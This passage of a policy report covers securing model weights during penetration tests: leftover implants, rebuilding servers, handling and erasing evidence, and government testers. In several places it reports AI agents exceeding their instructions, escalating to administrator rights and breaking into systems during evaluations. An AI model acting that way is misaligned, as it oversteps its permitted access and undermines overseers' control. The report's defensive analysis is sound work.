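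The domain deliberately outlives the test. At around $20, keeping it is a cheap precaution against an implant that everyone has missed.

Suppose a tester worries that a restart will stop the implant. At two in the morning, the tester creates a scheduled task that starts the implant again every night, with administrator rights, from a copy in a shared folder, but never records the task in the register.

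On 30 April, the testers delete the implant and the copy in the shared folder. All six checks succeed and both sides sign, but the task is still there. Every night it fails to find the missing file and stops, without causing any noticeable trouble.

In September, an intruder steals the password of a researcher who can write to the shared folder. If the intruder puts a program there under the missing file's name, the server will run it that night with administrator rights, giving the intruder access to any model weights the server can read.

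All the checks in the register could pass because each one looked only for a known item. Comparing the server's scheduled tasks with a list saved before the test would have revealed the extra task. Searching the logs for tasks created during the test would also have revealed it, provided the server logged task creation.

### Rebuilding instead of cleaning

The developer could also have wiped the server and reinstalled it from an image made before the test, which would have removed the task even though nobody knew it existed. Cleaning a machine requires someone to identify everything wrong with it, which rebuilding from a trustworthy copy avoids. Rebuilding should be the default for any machine on which testers gained administrator rights, because they could have changed almost anything, including the tools defenders would use to check it.

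Rebuilding a machine removes what an intruder left on it, but the new machine has the same undiscovered flaws as the old one. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it also removed a shared credential and blocked the routes that the agents had used to become administrators. A week later, agents used another previously unknown flaw to take control of the service again.

Wiping a server does not affect anything stored elsewhere. A stolen cloud key still works after the developer wipes the server where the testers found it. The testers' changes may also return if the developer rebuilds the server from an image made during the test, or if a script automatically copies old settings onto the new machine.

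Inference servers are usually good candidates for rebuilding, since a developer can take one out of service and reload the weights from the main store. The main store is harder to rebuild because the developer would have to move the weights elsewhere before wiping it, which creates another full copy. It may be safer to leave the weights where they are, rebuild the machines that control access to them, and check every permission on the store by hand.

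## Storing and destroying the evidence

Even a thorough clean-up of the developer's systems leaves evidence on the testers' laptops, where they saved it for their report. This evidence may describe a working route to the model weights.

### What testers collect

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments. It counts anything that supports a tester's conclusions as evidence. Its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) gives examples including screenshots, raw output from scanning tools, photographs, recordings, and files copied from systems that the testers broke into.

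Testers collect some sensitive information by accident. A screenshot of a folder may also show a colleague's chat message. A recording of network traffic contains whatever crossed the network at the time, and NIST, the American standards institute, warned in its 2008 guide to security testing that this can include employees' personal data.

| Evidence | What a thief could learn | When it loses most of its value |
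|---|---|---|
| Captured passwords and keys | How to log in | When the developer replaces them |
| Network maps and settings | Which machines can reach the weights | When the developer redesigns the network, perhaps years later |
| Screenshots | Anything on the screen, including internal names and messages | Varies |
| Command logs | Every step of the attack, in order | When the developer has fixed every flaw the testers used |
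| Draft and final reports | The shortest route, and which alarms failed | When the developer has fixed the flaws and the alarms |
| Test plan | Which systems the testers had to avoid | When someone tests those systems |

The test plan is sensitive even before the testers find anything. NIST recommends that it list the systems that are off limits and the network addresses the testers will use. Administrators may then set their monitoring to ignore those addresses during the test. A thief who reads the plan before the test ends would know that an attack from one of the testers' machines might not set off an alarm.

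Evidence also spreads as people work with it. A tester takes a screenshot on a laptop and uploads it to the team's server. A colleague pastes it into a draft report and emails the draft to a reviewer. The developer's staff then attach that page of the final report to a repair request. The screenshot exists in at least five places, and the testing firm may remember only the first two when it deletes its evidence.

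The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) has rules meant to prevent some of this spread. Its section *Pre-engagement Interactions* tells testers never to reuse one client's report as a template for another's, and never to hand out USB sticks containing test reports at conferences.

### How a report helps a thief

A stolen test report can be dangerous even if it contains nothing from the model. According to NIST, details of a network's design and weaknesses "would provide a blueprint and roadmap for exploiting the organization's information systems".

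Suppose testers report that a script on a research server includes the password for the account that runs backups, and that this account can read the weight store. They also report that the alert for large transfers counts each machine's traffic separately, so nobody would notice a thief who split the transfer across twenty machines. The testers may have spent a month and followed hundreds of dead ends to find this, but someone with the report and one researcher's stolen login could repeat most of the attack in an afternoon.

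The thief would still need that login, and a limit on the network's total outbound traffic could stop the transfer. The report mainly saves the thief time and helps them make fewer mistakes that defenders might notice.

The testers' report is most dangerous between the day they deliver it and the day the developer finishes its repairs. In one of PCI SSC's case studies, a clothing retailer corrects its high- and medium-severity flaws within 90 days. An AI developer that had to redesign access to its inference servers could easily take longer. The report also circulates most widely during this period, because the engineers making the repairs need to read it. The developer can reduce the exposure by sending each engineer only the relevant finding and letting very few people see how the findings fit together.

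An old test report can still help a thief after the developer has fixed the flaws it describes. PCI SSC points out that a flaw in one place may come from a working practice that has produced the same flaw elsewhere. A thief who reads the report can look for instances that the developer missed.

### Testing firms as targets

In a paper for the 2016 Black Hat conference, Wesley McGrew, who ran cyber operations at the security company Horne Cyber, explained why criminals might attack security testers. An intruder can gain access to the testers' clients, use the test as cover, and learn about flaws as the testers find them. Some testers also have attack tools that are not publicly available.

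In *Secure Penetration Testing Operations*, McGrew then looked at whether testers learn to protect themselves. He examined 23 works that teach penetration testing: 16 books, four standards or guidance documents, and the public material for three classes. He checked whether each work covered seven topics, such as securing the tester's own computer and protecting client data in storage, and whether it taught any insecure practice without a warning.

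Fourteen of the 23 works covered none of the seven topics, and only four covered more than two. Eight discussed how to protect stored client data, according to the results table. Twenty taught at least one insecure practice. Some told readers to move clients' data by unencrypted file transfer, or to send captured password hashes to online cracking services, which would then learn any password they recovered.

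McGrew made it easy for a work to pass. One paragraph on encrypting reports was enough to earn a book of over 500 pages a "yes". But he did the review alone and skimmed most pages for a few seconds each, so he may have missed some advice. The study is also ten years old and covers what testers read, which may differ from what they do. McGrew said he had seen the same bad habits in real tests, but he did not count attacks on testing firms. The paper is good evidence that training neglected this risk in 2016, but weak evidence about how a specialist firm hired by an AI developer behaves today.

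McGrew also demonstrated an attack on command-and-control software. Meterpreter, the program that Metasploit users often plant on a target, encrypted its traffic in common configurations, but mainly to avoid detection. It didn't check that it was connected to the right server, so an attacker who could intercept and alter the traffic could take over the tester's session, use it, and usually return it afterwards. By then Metasploit's developers had added a mode that checks the server's identity, but few people used it. In earlier talks, McGrew had shown that outsiders could take control of two hardware devices made for testers.

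An attacker who takes over a session this way doesn't have to wait for the report. A developer should therefore ask a testing firm how it protects evidence in transit as well as in storage, and have the firm demonstrate its set-up before the test begins.

### What three guides require

PTES, NIST and PCI SSC agree that evidence needs protection, but their rules differ on who should keep it and for how long.

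| Question | PTES | NIST (2008) | PCI SSC (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | All data on testers' systems, and all sensitive messages | All sensitive data, to a US government standard | Any card data that the tester keeps |
| Masking | Passwords and sensitive images in the report | No specific rule in its advice on data handling | Card numbers shortened or hashed, unless encrypted |
| Sharing | No third parties without the client's consent | Only people who need the data for their role | Available on request to the client and others named in the rules of engagement |
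| Retention | Until the client accepts the final report | Set in the test plan if the organisation has no rule | Tester keeps evidence "for a period of time" |
| Proof of destruction | Method and proof go to the client | Client's staff check the wiping if testers must give up all data | Not specified |

PTES has the strictest masking rule. Testers must leave passwords, including encrypted ones, out of the report or mask them so that readers can't guess them. They must also alter sensitive screenshots so that nobody can recover the hidden part. A black rectangle over a password in a document often doesn't meet this requirement, because the password may still be underneath. Cutting the password out and saving a new image is safer.

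NIST recommends storing the evidence on removable media or a system isolated from the everyday network, and using a separate login for the encrypted files so that someone who gets into the laptop can't automatically read them. It also recommends that testers staying in hotels lock their laptops in a safe or secure them with a cable. PTES adds that testers should ask the client which findings it wants in writing, since some are better explained in person.

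Guidance differs most on whether testers should keep evidence after the test. PTES tells them to destroy everything once the client accepts the report, whereas PCI SSC recommends keeping evidence in case the client asks for it later. PCI SSC makes an exception for card data, which it advises testers not to store, or to wipe at the end of the test if they do. That exception is the better model for weights and the passwords that protect them, because a thief can use both immediately.

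These guides were not written for AI developers, and PCI SSC issued a newer edition of its guidance in 2017. A developer can use them as a list of questions for its contract, but it has to answer the one about retention on its own.

### When an AI agent carries out the test

If an AI agent carries out part of a test, its transcript is also evidence. The agent's software sends the output of each command back to the model, so if the output includes a settings file containing a password, the company that runs the model receives the password. The software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so it may send the password hundreds of times.

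The provider may keep these requests for some time, for example to look for misuse. A security test looks much like misuse, so an automated check might flag the conversation and pass it to an employee to read. If the testing firm deletes its own transcript, that does not delete the provider's copy.

PTES forbids testers to share a client's data with third parties without consent. The rule appears in the same sentence as a ban on outside password-cracking services, but it also applies to an outside model provider. A testing firm should therefore ask the client before it uses a hosted model. An AI developer has an unusual reason to refuse, because the provider may be a direct competitor and would then hold a step-by-step account of how to reach the developer's weights.

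The safest arrangement is to run the model on machines that the developer controls. The developer could use its own model or one with openly published weights. If it uses its own, it must keep the transcripts out of its training data, or a later model might learn passwords and details of the defences from them. If the models it can run itself are weaker than a competitor's, they may find fewer flaws. The developer might therefore reasonably use the competitor's model for early work on public-facing systems, then switch to one on its own machines before the agent gets close to the systems that hold the weights.

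If a hosted model is necessary, software can replace each secret with a placeholder before the text leaves the network. The model might then write a command containing "PASSWORD-7", and the software would insert the real password when it runs the command. This works for keys in a recognisable format, but the software would probably miss an engineer's note that describes a password without writing it out, such as one saying that it is a pet's name. Placeholders also don't hide the network map that the model builds as it works.

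PTES, NIST and PCI SSC wrote their rules before AI agents could do this work. In March 2025, the PCI council announced guidance on using AI in its assessments, according to its blog (Malone, *Coffee with the Council Podcast*, 2025). Those assessments check compliance with the card industry's rules, which is different from letting an agent attack a network. Until more specific guidance exists, testing contracts should state which model is used, which company runs it, and how long each party keeps the transcripts.

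### Clearing, purging and destroying

Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and recovery software can often find the contents. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) describes three more reliable methods:

- **Clear** replaces data through the device's ordinary commands, usually by overwriting it. This stops someone with standard recovery software.
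- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, but may leave the device usable. It relies on special erase commands built into the device, or on cryptographic erasure.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection and also makes the device unusable, for example by melting or burning it.

Overwriting can miss data on flash storage, which most modern laptops use. These drives have spare capacity that the user can't reach, and they move data to spread the wear. In NIST's example, a drive holds 1,024 gigabytes but offers the user only 900. An old screenshot may remain in the other 124 gigabytes after the tester has overwritten everything visible. NIST advises against overwriting hard drives many times, as people used to do (in some cases 39 times), because it adds very little protection.

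Purging with built-in commands reaches those hidden areas, provided the manufacturer implemented the commands correctly. Strong magnets, an older way to purge hard drives, don't reliably erase flash storage. NIST warns that shredding or pulverising a drive is suitable only for the least sensitive information, because data is now so densely packed that small fragments can still hold it. If a laptop has held information that could be used to reach model weights, the developer should insist on purging or a stronger form of destruction.

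None of these methods works well for evidence in cloud storage, because the customer can't reach the physical drives. NIST says cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option there.

The final guidelines, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September. They leave the details of most techniques to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, but expand the advice on cryptographic erasure, according to NIST (2025).

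### Cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. According to NIST's draft, it typically takes a fraction of a second, however much data there is. A developer could set it up like this for a security test:

1. Before the test, the developer creates an encrypted store with a new, random data key. Software encrypts every piece of evidence before writing it to disk.
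2. The developer encrypts the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key. It keeps the encrypted data key beside the evidence and the wrapping key in a separate device built to protect keys.
3. When a tester opens the store, the device decrypts the data key and sends it to the memory of the tester's machine.
4. At the end of the retention period, the developer lists every copy of the wrapping key and every machine that might still hold the decrypted data key.
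5. It shuts down those machines, checks that none has saved the data key to disk, and erases the wrapping key from the device and from any backup.
6. Someone tries to open the store and records that it fails.

After the key is destroyed, the encrypted evidence stays on the disk, but nobody can read it without breaking the encryption. The same is true of any backup that contains only the encrypted files, even one that everybody has forgotten. This is a big advantage over wiping, which affects only the devices that someone remembers to wipe. A testing firm that uses a separate key for each client can also erase one client's evidence while keeping the rest.

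Cryptographic erasure fails if another copy of the key survives. Many companies keep recovery keys for employees who forget their passwords, and the recovery service may back up its own records. NIST's draft advises against trusting cryptographic erasure where such copies exist unless the organisation is very confident about how and where they are kept. The draft also cautions about encryption done purely in software, which often stores keys as ordinary files, and in most cases recommends combining it with another method.

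Destroying the encryption key doesn't erase data that was written to the disk before encryption began. If a tester saves a screenshot to an ordinary folder on the first day and moves it into the encrypted store on the second, traces of the unencrypted file may remain on the drive. NIST rules out cryptographic erasure as a way to purge a drive if data was stored on it before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether any was.

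The method also fails if someone has copied the evidence out in readable form. People can easily do this by accident with backup software. When an encrypted laptop is on and unlocked, the backup program reads the files in decrypted form and may save them unencrypted. Emailing or printing a report also leaves a readable copy.

### What a certificate of destruction shows

After wiping a device, the testing firm may give the developer a certificate of destruction. NIST's draft includes a sample form. A useful certificate identifies the device, the method, the date and the person who did the work. The developer can compare the certificates with the list of machines the firm said it was using, and ask about any missing certificate or serial number that doesn't match.

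But a certificate only records a claim, and even an accurate one covers a particular device and can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. An honest firm may overlook a copy, as OpenAI did when it locked down its research models, and a testing firm has less reason to search thoroughly for a client's screenshots than OpenAI had to search for its own models.

The 2008 NIST guide describes organisations that bar outside testers from all test data after the final report is submitted. It recommends that a qualified member of the client's staff check the wiping. This is better than relying on the testing firm's word, although the employee can inspect only the machines the firm presents. The developer will have much better evidence if it controlled where the data went from the start. If the test data never left the developer's machines, the transfer logs can help to show that, and the certificate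 matters less.

### Reasons to keep evidence longer

The developer may need the evidence after the final report, even though deleting it as soon as possible is the obvious way to protect it. When engineers claim to have fixed a flaw, testers should repeat the original attack to check. PTES says retests should take place within a set time after the testers deliver the final report, but it also tells testers to destroy their data when the client accepts that report. Testers who follow both rules may have to reconstruct the attack from the report alone. A good report makes this possible, but testers could see from the raw output that a small change in the command gets around the repair.

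Keeping records of a test also helps settle disputes. If a service crashes during a test, the developer may blame the testers, and NIST notes that recordings of their actions can help them respond. If the developer finds an unknown administrator account a year later, it will want to know whether the testers created it. NIST recommends that each log entry include at least the time, the tester's name, the testing and target machines, the tool and the command, which is enough to answer most such questions.

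Sometimes nobody knows there is anything to investigate until much later. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it reviewed old evaluation transcripts. If it had deleted each transcript when the evaluation ended, it would probably not have found them. In a related case, when testers discover signs of an earlier intruder, PTES has them save their logs, compute a hash of them and give everything to the client.

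Regulators may also want evidence. Signatories of the EU's code of practice may have to share external reviewers' reports with the AI Office, and a government body that takes part in a test may have its own duty to keep records. These are reasons to keep a report, but weaker reasons to keep captured passwords, since a regulator can judge the test without them.

Most of these needs concern logs, transcripts and reports. Passwords have almost no value as evidence once the developer has replaced them, but until then they are the easiest item for a thief to use. A developer can therefore delete passwords first without losing much.

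### Who should hold the evidence

The simplest solution is for the developer to keep all the evidence in an encrypted store that the testers can no longer open once they have delivered the report. The developer then doesn't need to rely on the testers to delete it.

The testing firm has good reason to object, because the developer could alter or delete a log that showed the firm had done nothing wrong. The firm can protect itself by keeping a hash of each log, which won't match an altered version. A hash can't replace a deleted log, so the contract should also require the developer to keep each log for a fixed period. The developer should store the evidence well away from the network it describes. Otherwise an intruder on that network could find instructions for reaching the weights.

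Splitting the key gives both sides more control. The developer generates a random string of bits as long as the key and combines the two, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. A real key would have 256 bits, but in a four-bit example, if the key is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the result is 1101. One side keeps 0110 and the other keeps 1101. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key, but combining them the same way gives 1011 again.

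With a split key, a thief has to steal a share from each organisation. Either organisation alone can also make the evidence unreadable by destroying its share, provided nobody has kept a copy of the whole key. But this also lets either one destroy evidence it dislikes or lose it through carelessness. A more elaborate method splits the key into three shares, any two of which can recover it. If a law firm holds the third share, a thief still needs two, but neither organisation can destroy the evidence alone. Two of the three holders would have to destroy their shares and any copies.

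Split keys protect evidence only while nobody is using it. When the two sides combine their shares to prepare a retest, the whole key exists on one machine, and anyone who controls that machine can copy it. Split keys therefore work best for material that people seldom open, such as raw logs. They would be inconvenient for a report that engineers consult every day.

Setting separate periods for different kinds of evidence would help even if the developer adopted neither of these arrangements. The following schedule is constructed, for a test in which the developer holds the evidence:

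| Evidence | When to delete it | Reason for keeping it until then |
|---|---|---|
| Captured passwords and keys | As soon as the developer has confirmed that the old ones fail | The developer must know which to replace |
| Screenshots, tool output and copied files | After a successful retest, with a review at six months if repairs are late | Testers may need them to repeat the attack |
| Command logs and AI transcripts, with secrets removed | When no backup from the test period remains | A restored backup may bring back something the testers installed |
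| Full report | When a later test has covered the same systems | The next testers can check for old flaws |
| Summary without technical details | When the law and the contract allow | Managers and regulators may ask what happened |

The six-month review is needed because repairs often run late. Without it, the rule for screenshots would let the developer keep them indefinitely by never finishing the repair. If the flaw is still unfixed at the review, the developer has to decide whether to fix it or accept it, and can delete the screenshots either way.

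Someone must also be able to pause the scheduled deletion of relevant files if the developer suspects a real intrusion or either side expects a lawsuit. That person should record the reason and set a new date, because a pause that nobody reviews would leave the evidence at risk of theft for years.

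## Government testers and what they keep

A developer can write deletion dates into a private firm's contract and hire a different firm next time if the first ignores them. It has less power over a government tester, which may have to keep records by law, may classify what it finds, and may want the findings for its own operations. The government bodies known to work with AI developers evaluate models and do not, as far as the public knows, run test attacks on the developers' networks, but some evaluations could still put model weights on government machines.

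### Who tests for the state

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

AISI depends on American companies and, lately, the American government for access to models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities deemed them secure. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the institute would again test the latest models before release. Asked whether this would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If access can end that suddenly, the developer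 and the institute need to agree beforehand what happens to material the institute already holds.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre has since changed its name to CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI". It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent director, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, which carries Associated Press reporting.

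In June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency. The order lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order rules out any compulsory licence for new models, so developers can refuse access.

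"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

### When an evaluation moves the weights

All these arrangements concern what models can do. No government body appears to have publicly described an authorised attack on an AI developer's defences. There is a clear case for such a test, because few private testers know how the most capable states attack, and RAND's two highest security levels are meant to stop those attackers.

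A model evaluation can create some of the same danger if the weights have to leave the developer's systems. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A classified network is normally cut off from a developer's public servers, so the model and its weights would usually have to be installed inside it. NIST did not say in its announcement who controls such a copy or who confirms that it has been deleted.

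Defense One points out that "access" can mean several things. The NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, in which case the weights stay where they are. Or it might run a version inside a government environment, which could create another place to steal the weights from. A developer that agrees to "access" without specifying which kind leaves open the most important question about its weights, which is where they will be kept.

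Access can also spread from one agency to another. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's work. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Claude Mythos Preview through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A developer that approves one agency's security may therefore end up relying on the security of several agencies.

American agencies have come closest to publishing advice on testing a laboratory's defences with ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA (the agency that protects civilian government networks) issued on 16 October 2026. The practices concern AI agents that exceed their instructions, as OpenAI's did in July. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want developers to watch channels through which someone could copy weights. They also recommend having both people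 and AI systems attack the controls, but using AI systems only where stray actions could not harm critical systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that developers should design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. The agencies are not offering to test developers' defences themselves.

### Unpublished terms

The June order provides for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use of the models, but leaves the details to a framework that agencies had 60 days to design. Mondaq, a legal publisher, noted that these details would include the safeguards for model weights.

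The White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, so at least three developers know roughly what the government proposed. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency must delete its test data, how soon it must report a leak, or whether it may share material with another agency.

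In September, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and may entrench the largest companies' models. Secrecy could also weaken small laboratories' security, because a laboratory that receives the terms shortly before a test has little time to notice what they leave out.

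Publishing the rules on storage and deletion would help a thief very little. Knowing which server holds the evidence or which flaws are still unfixed would help more, but a general framework does not need to include either.

### The White House accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to have internal controls, an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them, and a board committee to receive the reports.

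The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is closer to a test of defences than a model evaluation is. But the controls are mainly for monitoring the models, for example to make sure they do not hack other systems. An auditor could meet the accord's terms without trying to steal any weights.

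The accord does not create a government auditor or prescribe a method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. Each company will therefore bring in outside auditors, and the protections for private testers (vetting, separate accounts, deletion dates) suit them better than protections designed for government testers. The companies could include a rule on what auditors may keep in their common standards. This would take little effort and would spare each company from negotiating the rule alone.

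### Four differences from a contractor

Public bodies usually can't delete official records whenever they choose. American agencies, for example, generally have to follow disposal schedules approved by the National Archives. A contractor can promise to wipe its notes when the developer accepts the final report, but an official might be unable to keep the same promise. Some working papers have short retention periods, so the problem is manageable if lawyers settle before the test which material counts as a record. Captured passwords are easiest to keep out of government archives if the government never receives them.

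State testers might break into a developer's network with a technique that their agency also uses abroad. A full account of the attack would reveal the technique, so the agency might classify the report. The engineers who have to fix the flaw may then be unable to read about it. At best they are told to replace a component, without the explanation that would help them find the same mistake elsewhere.

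The June order already allows something similar for model evaluations. The government shares its classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn what the NSA concluded about its model (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA applies a test "you can't see or contest". He was objecting to how the agency labels models, but this secrecy would be more serious after a security test, because a developer that can't see the results may leave its weights exposed. An agreement can reduce this risk by requiring an unclassified description of every flaw found in the developer's systems and by limiting testers to techniques they are willing to explain.

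**Remedies.** A developer can withhold a contractor's fee, sue the firm and warn others about it. It has few such options against an intelligence agency. Under a clause common in executive orders, the June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If an agency ignored the order's promise of confidentiality, a developer would need a separate agreement or a statute to rely on, and even a successful lawsuit would not bring back stolen weights.

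The NSA wants to use AI models in its own work as well as test them. It has been using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. A June directive also told agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay.

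A company can cut off a government user as long as it controls the servers. Anthropic has refused to relax its limits on certain military uses, which led the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls. An agency with its own copy of the weights would not have lost access, and could in practice ignore the company's restrictions, whatever the law said. No agency is publicly known to have tried to obtain weights through a test. But a developer would not normally hire a testing firm that also wanted to use the model it was testing, and it can't avoid that conflict of interest when the NSA is the tester.

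Government testers have advantages too. Their staff may have passed stricter background checks than a private firm could arrange, and they don't work for the developer's competitors. An official who leaks classified material can go to prison, while a contractor who breaks a secrecy agreement may face only a lawsuit.

### Who decides whether to disclose a flaw

An intelligence agency might want to exploit an unknown flaw that a state tester finds in widely used software. The American government decides whether to tell the software's maker through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) contains the current rules. The government published them after allegations that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws it had withheld, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

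The process starts when the government learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known. An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. Agencies with an interest then weigh the benefit of fixing the flaw against the value of keeping it secret, and the government either discloses it or restricts knowledge of it. The policy favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

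The policy probably covers flaws that officials find when they test a company with its consent. An earlier version, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), covered flaws that officials or their contractors discovered and flaws that companies reported to the government. But the current policy makes an exception when an agreement with a private company, such as a non-disclosure agreement, limits what the government may disclose. A broad secrecy clause in the testing agreement could therefore stop officials from warning the maker of the flawed software. The clause should allow such warnings as long as they don't identify the tested company.

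How far this helps an AI developer depends on the kind of flaw:

| What the testers find | Does the process probably cover it? | What could go wrong for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown flaw in commercial backup software | Probably, unless the testing agreement limits disclosure | The government might restrict it and leave the developer exposed |
| An unknown flaw in the developer's own inference software | Possibly, since the policy covers "information systems and technologies" | Officials may disagree about whether one company's private software belongs in the process |
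| A badly set permission on the weight store | Probably not, since it is one company's mistake and not a flaw in a technology | Only the testing agreement obliges anyone to report it |
| A password in an engineer's script | No | The same |

The most awkward case is in the first row. Suppose state testers reach the weights through a flaw in backup software that thousands of organisations use, some of them abroad. The developer wants to switch the software off immediately. The agency may prefer to wait while officials decide whether to tell the software's maker, because the developer's engineers might warn the maker themselves. In the meantime, anyone else who knows of the flaw can reach the weights the same way.

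A developer should agree with government testers on how they will handle the flaws they find before it lets them in. The agreement could require them to tell the developer about every flaw in its systems within a day, whatever the government later decides about telling anyone else. If the agency refused, the developer would learn its priorities before testing began. The developer would also want the right to tell the maker of the flawed product, though it should expect more resistance to that.

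The June order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. The NSA helps to run both the clearinghouse and the older process, which may decide to keep a flaw secret instead of getting it fixed. The order doesn't specify which process applies when an agency finds a flaw during a test at an AI company.

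### The 2024 intrusion at CISA

Government systems that store security information can also be breached. In January 2024, an intruder broke into a CISA system that held security information about American chemical plants. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* dates the intrusion to 23 to 26 January and lists the plants' assessments of their own weaknesses and their site security plans among the information the intruder may have reached. These documents are the chemical industry's nearest equivalent to a report on how to reach a store of weights.

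The intruder got in through a flaw in a remote-access device made by the software company Ivanti. According to the CISA statement quoted by Security Affairs, the intruder installed a web shell, a program for sending commands to a hacked machine, and used it several times over two days. CISA found no access beyond the device and no sign that data had left the system.

Encryption may have limited the damage. The Record reports that CISA told companies all the data in the system was encrypted and the keys were hidden from the type of access the intruder had. If this is right, the intruder might have been unable to read the plants' security plans even after copying all of them, but CISA still warned everyone affected.

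The Record's publisher first reported the intrusion in March, when CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline. CISA did not write to the affected plants until 20 June, 146 days after the intrusion ended (CISA, 2024). An AI developer in their position would have spent those months unaware that an intruder might know its weakest points. Contracts with private firms can require notice within a day or two, and an agreement with an agency should require the same.

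The system also held personal details that companies had submitted so that the government could check people for terrorist links. CISA (2024) notified those people in a separate letter. A government body that vets a developer's staff might build a similar file on the people who can access the weights. A thief could use that file for phishing even if they learned nothing else.

The breach shows that an agency whose job is to advise others on security can have the same trouble with a vulnerable remote-access device as anyone else. One case is not enough to tell how often governments lose such material, or whether they protect it worse than testing firms do.

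### Why the state wants evidence

A government that keeps nothing from its tests has to trust the developer's account of its own security. For example, outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI's agents could have reached any weights in the July 2026 incident. An agency with its own copy of the logs could try to find out years later, even if OpenAI lost interest.

Regulators also need evidence to enforce rules. If a developer publicly promises to limit outgoing traffic and a test shows that it doesn't, a regulator who keeps only the testers' verdict may be unable to prove it in court. The developer could fix the system the next day and deny the flaw had existed.

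Under the October guidance, developers should also preserve weights and test environments as evidence after an incident, as far as investigators need them, and share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. A preserved copy of the weights is another copy to protect, so it should stay in the developer's guarded store, where investigators can work on it.

Warning other companies may be the best reason. Developers use much of the same software and share some of the same testing firms, so a flaw at one may well exist at another. A developer has little incentive to tell its rivals how someone broke in, but an agency that works with several companies can recognize a shared flaw and warn them all without naming the first victim.

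This argument works only if the agency warns people. In June 2026, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its evaluations. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed out that CAISI's published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had let American businesses avoid DeepSeek's unsafe models. Months later, according to N+, the centre was still not publishing, and critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. If a government collects developers' secrets and tells nobody what it has learned, it adds to the risk of theft without helping other developers.

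Outside checks on the agencies would help, but they would also give more people access to the test evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It suggests adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess and already have secure facilities. If the government also had these assessors check security tests, they could read the evidence where the agency or the developer already keeps it, instead of creating another store of it.

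### Ways to inspect without taking the evidence away

The state can get much of what it wants without a copy of everything the testers collected. The main arrangements differ in what they leave for later and in what a thief could steal from the government:

| Arrangement | What the state can do later | What a thief could steal from the state |
|---|---|---|
| The agency keeps the evidence | Re-examine all of it | The whole route to the weights |
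| Inspectors read it on the developer's premises and remove nothing | Rely on their memory and a short, agreed report | The short report |
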